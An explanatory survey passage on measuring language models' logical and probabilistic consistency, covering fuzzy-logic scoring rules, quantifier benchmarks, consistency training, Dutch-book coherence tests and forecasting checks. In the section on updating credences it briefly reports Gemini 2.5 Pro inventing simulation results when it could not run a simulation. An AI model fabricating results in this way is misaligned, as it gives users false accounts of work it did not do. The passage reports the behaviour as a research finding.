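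If a reply is short to degree 0.6 and polite to degree 0.9, "short and polite" holds to degree 0.6 under the Gödel rule, 0.54 under the product rule and 0.5 under the Łukasiewicz rule. The Gödel rule counts only the worst shortfall, so making the reply perfectly polite wouldn't raise its score. The Łukasiewicz rule adds the shortfalls, here 0.4 and 0.1. The results differ more when there are more requirements. A reply that meets each of ten requirements to degree 0.9 scores 0.9, about 0.35 and 0 under the three rules, respectively, so the choice of rule could decide whether it passes.

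The "if" rules come closest to checking reasoning. Suppose a shop refuses refunds on worn shoes, and Ana's shoes are worn to degree 0.8. A chatbot offers her half her money back, which we could count as refusing the refund to degree 0.5. The statement "if the shoes are worn, the shop refuses the refund" then holds to degree 0.5, 0.625 or 0.7, depending on the rule. It would hold completely if the conclusion were at least as true as the premise, which here means refusing the refund to degree 0.8 or more.

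This graded check differs from entailment as fuzzy logicians usually define it. *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko, 2026) uses the standard definition for Łukasiewicz logic, under which premises entail a conclusion if it has degree 1 whenever they all do. Entailment in this sense either holds or doesn't, and premises that can't all have degree 1 still entail everything. The definition also doesn't specify what follows from a premise that is only true to degree 0.8, the case that led the tester to fuzzy logic.

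### Contradictions by degree

Suppose a model gives a claim a score of 0.7 and, when asked separately, gives its negation 0.5. The conjunction of the two then has a degree of truth of 0.5 under the Gödel rule, 0.35 under the product rule and 0.2 under the Łukasiewicz rule. A fuzzy consistency test could report the conjunction's degree of truth as the degree of contradiction.

The Łukasiewicz value equals the negation violation that Mohammad and Hasan calculated from a model's probabilities, but it treats its inputs as degrees of truth. If a claim is true in 70% of possible situations and its negation in 50%, both must be true in at least 20%, although they should never both be true. Both tests therefore give a score of 0.2. A model that commits to nothing also passes both tests vacuously.

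The other two rules are less suitable for this purpose. A model that gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.3 has followed the rule for "not" exactly. The Łukasiewicz rule reports no contradiction, but the Gödel rule reports 0.3 and the product rule 0.21. Their scores partly measure how far the claim is from being clearly true or clearly false. (Many logicians use a different "not" with the Gödel and product rules, which makes the negation of anything above 0 completely false. A claim and its computed negation can then never both hold to any degree, but the negation no longer distinguishes a claim at 0.01 from one at 0.99.)

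### When the doubt is about facts

The main objection to fuzzy scores is that these rules can't work for probabilities, because the probability of a compound statement also depends on how its parts are related.

In the smudged receipt example, suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to A, the statement that Ana bought more than 30 days ago. "Not A" then also has probability 0.5. The probability of "A and A" is 0.5, while the probability of "A and not A" is 0. A rule that uses only the probabilities of the two parts must return the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong at least once. The Gödel rule gives 0.5, which is right only for "A and A". The Łukasiewicz rule gives 0, which is right only for "A and not A". The product rule gives 0.25, which is wrong for both. Fuzzy rules can also give a score below 1 to a statement that is certain. "Ana bought more than 30 days ago, or she didn't"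 is true whatever the date on the receipt, but the Gödel rule gives it 0.5.

When applied to probabilities, each rule for "and" amounts to an assumption about how the statements are related. The Łukasiewicz rule gives the lowest possible probability that both statements are true, and the Gödel rule gives the highest. The product rule is correct if the statements are independent. In an example from Marra and colleagues, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.05. Either one sets off an alarm, which Mary hears with probability 0.3, and she calls if she hears it. Adding up the probabilities of all the situations in which Mary calls gives 0.0435. The product rules also give 0.0435, because the events are independent and each appears only once. The Gödel rules give 0.1, more than twice the correct value, and the Łukasiewicz rules give 0.

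Computing a compound sentence's degree of truth from the degrees of its parts is easier to defend for vague words. Once we know a reply's exact length and wording, no further fact about how shortness and politeness are connected could change the degree to which it is both short and polite. People also say things like "it's short and it isn't" about borderline cases, so it may be reasonable to give that sentence a degree of truth above 0.

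But a version of the same problem arises with a reply halfway between short and long. "Short and brief" seems about half true of it and "short and long" seems false, although both words in each pair score 0.5. A tester can avoid this by not combining words that measure the same thing, but someone has to identify those words by their meanings, because the scores don't show which ones they are.

Defenders of fuzzy logic have a good reply to objections about probability. In 1995 the logician Petr Hájek and colleagues proposed treating "it will probably rain" as a graded statement whose degree of truth is the probability of rain. Flaminio and colleagues build on this approach. They treat "probably sunny and warm" as a basic statement, whose degree comes from probability theory rather than from the degrees of "probably sunny" and "probably warm". The Łukasiewicz rules combine only complete statements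 about probability, such as "rainy days are more common than sunny ones".

This is a sound way to use both kinds of number, but it accepts the critics' point that probability theory has to handle doubt about facts. Testers would also have to change what they do. Someone who applies a fuzzy "and" to a model's probabilities for two claims gets the degree to which each claim is probable, rather than the probability that both are true.

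Fuzzy logic can also be defended on practical grounds. Marra and colleagues note that a fuzzy formula grows only in proportion to the rules it encodes, while the formula for an exact probability can grow exponentially. They add that the fuzzy version changes the logic, so it takes less computation but measures something other than the exact probability.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, give fuzzy logic a more philosophical role. They tentatively propose that we could see reasoning models as "fuzzy reasoners", whose outputs rest on vagueness rather than probability because the models lack sensory perception and common sense. But never having seen Ana's receipt gives a model a reason to be unsure of the date without making the date itself vague. As evidence that the idea can work, they cite *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge* (Zheng, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which contains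 less fuzzy logic than its title suggests.

### Fuzzy judges and coherence graphs

Hardly anyone has tested fuzzy rules directly as a check on whether a language model's output is consistent. Researchers could ask people to rate how short, how polite, and how "short and polite" a set of replies are, then see which rule best predicts the combined ratings from the separate ones. They could also compare fuzzy contradiction scores with people's judgments about which pairs of claims conflict. The closest studies use graded labels or membership functions for other purposes.

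Zheng and colleagues collected 2,302 messages that medical students had written to simulated patients in a training system at the University of Cincinnati. Seven human judges rated each message on four scales:

- professionalism, with three levels from "unprofessional" to "appropriate"
- medical relevance, with three levels
- ethical behaviour, with five levels from "dangerous" to "safe"
- distraction from the case, with four levels

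The researchers kept the most common rating on each scale and trained language models to predict it. In one of their examples, a student's insult to the patient counted as unprofessional and irrelevant but "mostly safe".

Accuracy on the 461 test messages was between 82% and 84% on each scale. The abstract claims over 90% for major criteria, but the results table doesn't show this. The paper also claims an advantage over always predicting the most common label, but the table doesn't include that baseline's score. The paper notes that most students behave professionally, so a program that always answered "appropriate" might do quite well.

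The "fuzzy sets" are ordered labels. The model picks one label per scale, and the reported method has no rule for combining "professional" with "relevant". Keeping only the most common rating also discards much of what a degree of truth might capture. A message that four of seven judges call borderline gets the same label as one that all seven call borderline. The model also outputs a number, such as 0.99 when it labels "Chest xray" as not distracting, but that number measures its confidence in the label, not how distracting the message is.

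*Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) attaches fuzzy numbers to the premises themselves. Coherence-driven inference is a method from cognitive science for deciding which of several conflicting statements to accept. It represents each statement as a point in a graph, with positive links between statements that support each other and negative links between statements that contradict each other. It then divides the statements into an accepted group and a rejected group so that as many of the negative links as possible run between the groups.

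People have nearly always drawn these graphs by hand. To test whether language models could do it, Huntsman and Thomas generated 76 graphs of 5 to 23 statements and wrote the statements to match, such as "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". Nine models then had to recover each graph from its statements. In some versions, a membership function gave each property a number, so a room might be 0.619 hot.

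The numbers made little difference. On graphs with few links, o1-mini had an average F1 of 0.90 both with plain statements and at the highest level of uncertainty, and QwQ-32B had 0.92 in both cases. Graph density mattered much more. On dense graphs, o1-mini scored 0.69 and 0.68, respectively.

This isn't strong evidence that models can reason with degrees of truth. The prompt stated thresholds for the numbers, so a model could convert each number back to "hot" or "not hot" and then compare plain statements. The correct links were also the same with and without the numbers, so the main test didn't measure whether models gave a slight conflict less weight than a severe one. Huntsman and Thomas tried this separately by asking o1-mini to give weaker links to less certain statements. They show a pair of graphs where it worked, but report no scores. They also describe the numbers as expressing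 uncertainty, although 0.619 hot could mean either a fairly warm room or a 61.9% chance of a hot one. And because each link joins only two statements, the four refund premises would produce no negative links.

### Most of most students

Words like "most", "some" and "few" are vague, and they often appear in premises. *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (2023) introduced QuRe, a human-annotated dataset of such words in context, and a method that combined an entailment classifier with reasoning about why a speaker would choose one word over another. The paper reported that models using this method interpreted the words much as people do.

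Results on FRoG, a 2024 benchmark, were less encouraging. FRoG hides the quantifier in a statement, and the model has to restore it. For example, given that 15 of 20 students passed, the model has to decide whether this is "most" or "some". *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) reports that GPT-4 chose correctly 33–48% of the time without examples, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among eight options, and that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. These results are for models that are now old. When Zhang and Alanwar trained open models on the easier half of FRoG and tested them on the harder half, the largest model did best. It had 72 billion parameters and got 76.5%, while a model with 7 billion got 50.5%.

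Their own system adds a small component to a language model that works in three steps:

1. Extract a proportion p between 0 and 1 from the model's internal representation of the sentence.
2. Compare p with a learned centre for each of the eight quantifiers. During training, each quantifier also has a bell-shaped membership function around its centre.
3. Choose the quantifier with the nearest centre.

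Because the centres are in order, a larger p can never get a smaller quantifier. The component can also combine quantifiers by multiplication. The centre for "most" is about 0.78, so "most of most students" comes to 0.78 × 0.78, or about 0.61, which is closer to the centre for "some". Zhang and Alanwar describe this as the product rule for "and". But 78% of 78% is about 61% by ordinary arithmetic, and only the choice of a word for 61% is vague, so the example doesn't show that the product rule is right for combining vague statements.

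On single quantifiers, the component made almost no difference to accuracy (50.4%, against 50.5% for ordinary training, with the 7-billion-parameter model). It helped more on 900 combinations like "most of most", which none of the systems had seen in training, although all the scores were low. With labels based on QuRe, it got 31.5%, compared with 16.4% for ordinary training and 27.8% for a simpler version with fixed centres.

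The advantage over fixed centres was larger, 41.6% against 18.4%, in runs that started with evenly spaced centres and took the correct answers from each system's own centres. The two systems therefore had different answer keys, which makes this comparison hard to interpret. On 249 sentences from existing texts, the fixed centres did slightly better, 36.4% against 32.8%. Zhang and Alanwar attribute that to the labels, which came from those fixed centres.

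One of their tests does check consistency, using 200 pairs of sentences that state different proportions. The sentence with the larger proportion must not get the smaller quantifier. Calling 60% "most" and 80% "some" would be an error, wherever one thinks "most" begins. With the fuzzy component, the model was consistent on 96.4% of pairs, compared with 90.9% after ordinary training. Because the centres are ordered, the last step cannot cause errors, so the remaining ones must come from extracting the wrong proportion.

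Extraction was a much bigger problem when the sentence didn't state a number. On 40 sentences with phrases like "the vast majority", the system was right 15.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 73.3% when it was given the correct proportion. As with logic solvers, translating ordinary language into the formal system caused more errors than the calculation.

### Training on the probability that a rule holds

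Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, use probabilities instead of degrees of truth, and use them to train a model as well as to test it. They ask the model about each fact in a rule and read off the probability of a "yes". Then they add up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that satisfy the rule:

Pr(rule) = Σ p(z),

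where z runs over those combinations. Training minimizes −log Pr(rule), which is 0 when the rule is certain to hold and grows as it becomes less likely.

One of their rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.6 to "a daffodil is mortal". Three of the four true/false combinations satisfy the rule, with probabilities of 0.54, 0.06 and 0.04, which total 0.64. The combination that breaks the rule, a flower that is not mortal, has the remaining 0.36.

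From the same numbers, the Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz rules for "if" give fuzzy scores of 0.6, 0.67 and 0.7. Calanzone and colleagues object that a fuzzy score can change when someone rewrites a statement in an equivalent form. The contrapositive, "if a daffodil is not mortal, then it is not a flower", gets 0.1 under the Gödel rule and 0.25 under the product rule. The Łukasiewicz score stays at 0.7, but it rises to 0.8 if the condition appears twice, as in "if a daffodil is a flower and a flower, then it is mortal". The probability is 0.64 for all three versions. This is a serious objection to using fuzzy scores to test logical consistency, because the result depends partly on how the tester wrote the statement.

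The main experiments used BeliefBank, the collection of facts and rules about plants and animals, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the table, the factual score is an F1 score, and each of the other columns shows how often the model's answers obeyed that column's rule.

| Model | Factual score | Implication | Negation | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, no extra training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
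| 70 billion, no extra training | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion, ordinary training on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7 billion, trained on implication rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 7 billion, trained on implication and negation rules | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Training on both kinds of rule gave the best average score, well above the much larger model's. Training on implication alone produced nearly perfect scores on facts and implication, but the model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Testing only implication would have missed this failure. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on all the rules together when it is unclear which will matter.

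Calanzone and colleagues say that the training doesn't harm fluency, but the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 52.3 to 62.2. Llama 3.1's perplexity stayed the same, and its average consistency score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. The experiments compare the method with ordinary training, different prompts and the solver-based ConCoRD, but not with a model trained with fuzzy penalties. The case against fuzzy scores therefore rests on the argument about rewriting and on earlier work that Calanzone and colleagues cite.

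The probability is also exact only if the individual facts are independent given the model's internal state, because the method multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of a combination. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can bias what the model learns. For example, if the model gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the probability that exactly one is true comes out as 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the result is the same, even though those probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. Only confident answers, such as 0.99 and 0.01, bring the loss close to zero.

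This training does little harm when the question is whether an albatross is a bird. But if the date on Ana's receipt is unreadable, 0.5 and 0.5 may be the right answers, and the training would push the model towards more confidence than the receipt supports.

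## How do probabilistic tests measure inconsistency?

Probabilistic tests check whether a model's credences are coherent, meaning that at least one probability distribution fits all of them. Any single credence passes on its own. If the date on Ana's receipt is hard to read, one model might reasonably give a credence of 0.6 to the statement that she bought more than 30 days ago, and another might reasonably give it 0.4. But if the first model also gives 0.5 to the statement that she did not buy more than 30 days ago, its credences are incoherent. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities have to add up to 1, and these add up to 1.1.

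### Betting against a model

Testers measure how far a model's credences are from being coherent by imagining bets against them. They treat a credence of 0.6 as a willingness to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose a trader sells the model one ticket on each statement about Ana and collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader keeps 10 cents whatever the date was. A set of bets that guarantees one party a loss is called a Dutch book.

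The trader can also profit from credences that are too low. If a model gives 0.05 to both statements, the trader buys both tickets for 10 cents and receives a dollar. Low numbers for a claim and its negation were enough for a vacuous pass on Mohammad and Hasan's test, but they fail here, provided that the question is whether the claims are true and not whether they follow from something. (Giving 0.5 to both still passes.)

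Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that credences are coherent, meaning they fit some probability distribution, exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. A Dutch book is a set of bets, at prices set by the credences, that wins in every situation. If the credences fit a distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so no set of bets can win in every situation. It is harder to prove that a Dutch book always exists when the credences fit no distribution. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that this second result makes the theorem useful for testing models. A search for Dutch books covers everything the laws of probability imply about the collected answers, so a model that passes can't fail another coherence test on the same answers.

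A computer can find the most profitable Dutch book. Number the statements 1 to n and list the situations that they can distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if statement i is true in situation j and 0 otherwise, let pᵢ be the model's credence in statement i, and let bᵢ be the trader's stake on it, which is negative if the trader sells. The largest guaranteed profit is

ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

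The minimum is the trader's profit in the worst situation, and the maximum is taken over the bets to make that profit as large as possible. The total stake is limited because the trader could otherwise increase the profit forever by betting more. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. For the credences of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.05, because the trader made 10 cents on two one-dollar tickets, or 5 cents per ticket.

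Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, work through a case from a model's forecasts of the next day's return on a stock. The model gave:

- 0.4000 to a fall of at most one standard deviation
- 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation
- 0.8167 to a return somewhere in those two ranges

The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A trader buys a third of a ticket on each separate range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return lands in the combined range, one of the trader's tickets pays what the trader owes on the ticket sold. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays out. Either way, the trader keeps about 0.011 per unit staked.

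The same number measures how much the credences must change to become coherent. Raising the first two by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 is enough, and no smaller adjustment would be. Nobody can trade against these forecasts, so the profit is only a measure of incoherence.

Some very bad forecasters also pass this test. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%. A Dutch book has to make money in every situation, but the trader can't make any if all stocks do rise by 150%, because the forecaster has priced every true statement at 1 and every false one at 0. The forecaster is therefore coherent, and we can only find out how wrong the forecasts were by comparing them with the actual returns.

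### How much confidence do the premises support?

A logic solver can show that "Ana gets no refund" follows from Rule 1 and Fact 2, but not how confident a model should be in it when the premises are uncertain. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out a limit. Call 1 minus a statement's credence the doubt about it. If premises A₁ to Aₙ entail a conclusion C, coherent credences satisfy

1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A₁)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ)),

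so the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. This is because C can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.95 to Rule 1, because the policy may be out of date, and 0.90 to Fact 2, because the receipt is smudged. These doubts add up to 0.15, so to be consistent, the model must give "Ana gets no refund" at least 0.85. If it gives only 0.80, a trader can use its probabilities as prices for tickets that each pay 1 if the statement is true. The trader buys a ticket on "no refund" for 0.80 and sells tickets on the two premises for 1.85, which leaves 1.05. If both premises are true, the trader owes 2 but receives 1. If only one is true, the trader owes 1 and may receive nothing. The trader keeps at least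 0.05 in every case, or about 0.017 per unit staked.

The bound says little about long arguments. Twenty premises at 0.95 have a total doubt of 1, so the conclusion could coherently have a credence of 0. (The bound also assumes coherent credences in the premises, and premises that contradict each other can't all have high ones.)

Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, extends the bound to models that are only approximately coherent. If each of n steps in a derivation uses at most m side premises, each with a doubt of at most ε, and falls short of Adams's requirement by at most δ, the final doubt is at most the initial doubt plus n(mε + δ). The paper also says that overconfidence in a derived conclusion exposes a model to a Dutch book, but this doesn't follow from the inequality, which sets only a minimum for confidence in the conclusion. In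 the example above, a model could coherently give "Ana gets no refund" a probability of 0.99, since the shop might also refuse her because her shoes are worn.

### Why full coherence is hard to check

The linear program needs a list of every combination of true and false that the statements can jointly take. Thirty unrelated statements have 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Some methods avoid writing out the whole list, but none is known to be fast in every case, and there is good reason to think none will be.

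If someone gives every statement in a set a credence of 1, those credences are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together. A program that could quickly check any credences for coherence could therefore quickly decide whether any set of statements in propositional logic is consistent. Both problems are NP-complete, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists for such problems.

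Testers get around this by choosing statements that distinguish few situations, or by checking small groups of statements. Dragonevskiy describes the second approach using a trader who can bet on at most k statements at once. For a fixed k, the time needed to check every group grows manageably with the number of statements, but the trader will miss some errors. For example, if a stock's return must fall in one of four ranges and a model gives each range a probability of 0.3, any three probabilities add up to 0.9, which is coherent because the fourth range could have the remaining 0.1. The error shows only when all four are checked together, because they add up to 1.2.

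### Checks for answers that nobody can grade

Fluri and colleagues introduced consistency checks for models whose answers nobody can grade, as with the chess engine and the World Cup forecasts described earlier. Software engineers already had a similar technique, metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs on related inputs. They had mostly used it where the right answer took a lot of work to find rather than where it was beyond human knowledge.

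Fluri and colleagues put 380 forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in 1,220 variants. Two of their checks used negations and paraphrases. A third used quantities that can only change in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can't get slower in later years. The fourth used Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). They scored each violation from 0 to 1, and the table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2.

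| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last column shows results from an attempt to make GPT-4 more consistent by prompting it to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. This nearly eliminated large negation errors but didn't help with the other checks. The apparent increases on those checks could be due to chance, since there were only 104 paraphrase questions and 51 sets for Bayes' rule. The researchers also asked exactly the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

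The rows aren't comparable because the negation score is the difference between two probabilities, while the Bayes' rule score is the square root of a difference. A gap of 0.04 was therefore enough to count as strong for Bayes' rule, which probably explains part of GPT-4's poor result on that test.

### A common scale for ten checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wanted scores that they could compare and add up across checks. They also objected to using plain differences as scores. For example, credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 miss that total by 0.1, and so do credences of 0.89 and 0.01, but an error is usually more serious when one of the numbers is close to 0.

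Their arbitrage metric again uses a trader, but the prices now change as the trader bets. The trader moves each price to a new value and earns log(new price) − log(old price) if the statement turns out true, or the same expression with 1 minus each price if it turns out false. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee over the whole group of questions. For a claim and its negation with credences a and b, it is

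V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057.

Paleka and colleagues count only scores of 0.01 or more as violations, because real forecasters are never perfectly coherent. An election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful. A score of 0.01 roughly corresponds to giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

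Their frequentist metric deals with noise more directly. It imagines a forecaster who runs a good simulation of the world many times and reports how often each event happens. The answers of such a forecaster would be slightly inconsistent by chance, and the metric compares the actual inconsistency with that. For a claim and its negation the score is

|a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 ).

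The threshold is 0.129, which corresponds to 400 simulations and a 99% confidence level. Credences of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass.

The researchers collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 2,621 more from news articles, of which they used 1,000 to compare consistency with accuracy. All the questions were about events whose outcomes the researchers knew but the models did not. GPT-4o combined the questions into related groups. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups, with each question asked separately. The table lists the ten checks, where P is the forecaster's stated probability. It also shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini broke each rule on the questions from forecasting sites, and how strongly violations correlated with inaccuracy across forecasters. The measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between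 the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). All the figures use the arbitrage metric.

| Check | Coherent forecasts satisfy | o1-mini violations | Correlation with inaccuracy, forecasting sites | Correlation with inaccuracy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), if A and B mean the same | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
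| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A entails B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most P(A) + P(B) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
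| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities, Cond and CondCond, predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. With ten checks and few forecasters, some high correlations would appear by chance, but the same two checks would be less likely to rank highest on both sets by chance. Negation and Or gave conflicting results on the two sets, so they are poor predictors of accuracy.

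Better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains part of the correlation. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated accuracy with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and got 0.55 and 0.38. The arbitrage measure of consistency predicted accuracy a little better than MMLU error rates did, and the frequentist measure, with overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66, predicted it clearly better. The forecasters were all models from 2024, so o1-mini's violation rates are weak evidence about current systems.

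### Does removing inconsistency improve forecasts?

Because consistent forecasters may be more accurate, Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing GPT-4o-mini's inconsistencies would improve its forecasts. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks the model for the probability of an event and of related ones, such as its negation. It then calculates the coherent prices to which the trader would move those probabilities, and reports the new price for the original question. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the checks that the program used, but didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy.

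The trader's profit is by definition an improvement in the forecaster's total score across the whole group of questions, whatever happens, but ArbitrageForecaster reports only one of the answers, and that one can get worse. For example, if a model gives a claim 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim turns out true, the reported forecast for the claim is worse than before, while the forecast for the negation is better. A forecaster can also satisfy the negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence rules by giving 50% to everything, so correcting for those rules alone doesn't require better information about the world.

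Training a model for accuracy may improve its consistency more than training it for consistency improves its accuracy. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced violations on this benchmark without any training for consistency.

### How coherent are current models?

Andrews and Sarkar applied de Finetti's original measure to every answer at once, whereas Paleka and colleagues checked small groups. To keep this feasible, they divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges. This gives 14 events, such as "the return falls in one of the two outer ranges", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. Including all variations, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

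GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. On 6 of the 100 combinations, the profit was at least 0.01. Rounding can't explain this, because rounding to four decimal places, as the models did, could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199, about a hundred times as much. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

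The models nevertheless ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 possible pairs, 101 differed significantly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy.

Surprisingly, the most coherent of the 15 models was an open model about a year older than Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were also tested. This is weak evidence about which model is most coherent in general, because Andrews and Sarkar ran every model on its provider's default reasoning setting and asked only one kind of question. Some of the newer models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would distort their accuracy scores. Incoherence would still count against them, because a model that had memorized the outcomes could give coherent credences of 0 and 1.

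The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions that linked two stocks, or two days, increased the profit. Some increase is unavoidable, because an extra question can only give the trader more opportunities. So Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were related. Profits were still higher for the more closely related sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

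Small changes to the prompt mattered a great deal:

- Giving the model the frequency of each range over the past 60 days made its credences more coherent, but telling it to count them itself and adjust the result made them much less coherent.
- Naming the company, or adding a news headline about it, also made them less coherent.
- Asking about an event and its opposite in one session helped. Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the incoherence.
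- Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time.

Irrelevant remarks had the largest effects and could increase the profit about tenfold. The most harmful were "my gut says the probability is around 70%", from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting, and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this". Even a remark about having had coffee that morning made a significant difference. If someone's optimism is evidence about the stock, a coherent forecaster would raise some credences and lower others to match. Suggesting 70% with every question presumably moves the credences for an event and its opposite in the same direction.

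The test also works for events far in the future. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the next-day figure.

### Updating credences on new evidence

The tests so far cover credences at one moment, but a forecaster should also update them correctly when evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "Ana bought more than 30 days ago" and then learns that her receipt has the shop's new logo, which is on 20% of receipts that old and 90% of more recent ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by the probability of seeing the logo if that possibility is true. This gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the older purchase and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the more recent one, so the new credence should be 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.27), or about 0.34. A model that moved to 0.6 instead would have updated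 incorrectly, but its credences could still be coherent both before and after, as long as its credence in the opposite moved to 0.4.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first tested whether models' credences were coherent by putting 30 groups of related forecasting questions to each of three models. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, this fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group out of 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no stable set of credences that carries over between conversations. It is also possible that a model calculates its later answers from the earlier ones it can see, which is easier than having coherent credences to begin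 with.

They then tested updating with two tasks. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal, and the researchers compare its credences with those Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer would be for each animal. In ProteinWorld, the model classifies an invented protein from experimental results. The prompt gives all the starting probabilities and the probability of each result for each type of protein, so there is one correct answer.

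Without reasoning, all five open models tested soon drifted from the correct credences in both tasks. By the end, the probability they gave the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly and chose its own questions or experiments. Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors in the simple version of ProteinWorld. It also helped in 20 Questions, where Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

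A harder version of ProteinWorld cannot be solved exactly with a formula, so it needs a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but when it had no way to run one, it sometimes made up simulation results. When it could run Python, its credences were very close to the correct ones.

ProteinWorld therefore shows that models can do the calculation when given the probabilities. Outside such tasks, a forecaster usually has to estimate how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and nearly exact arithmetic doesn't help if those estimates are poor.

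### Training a model against a trader

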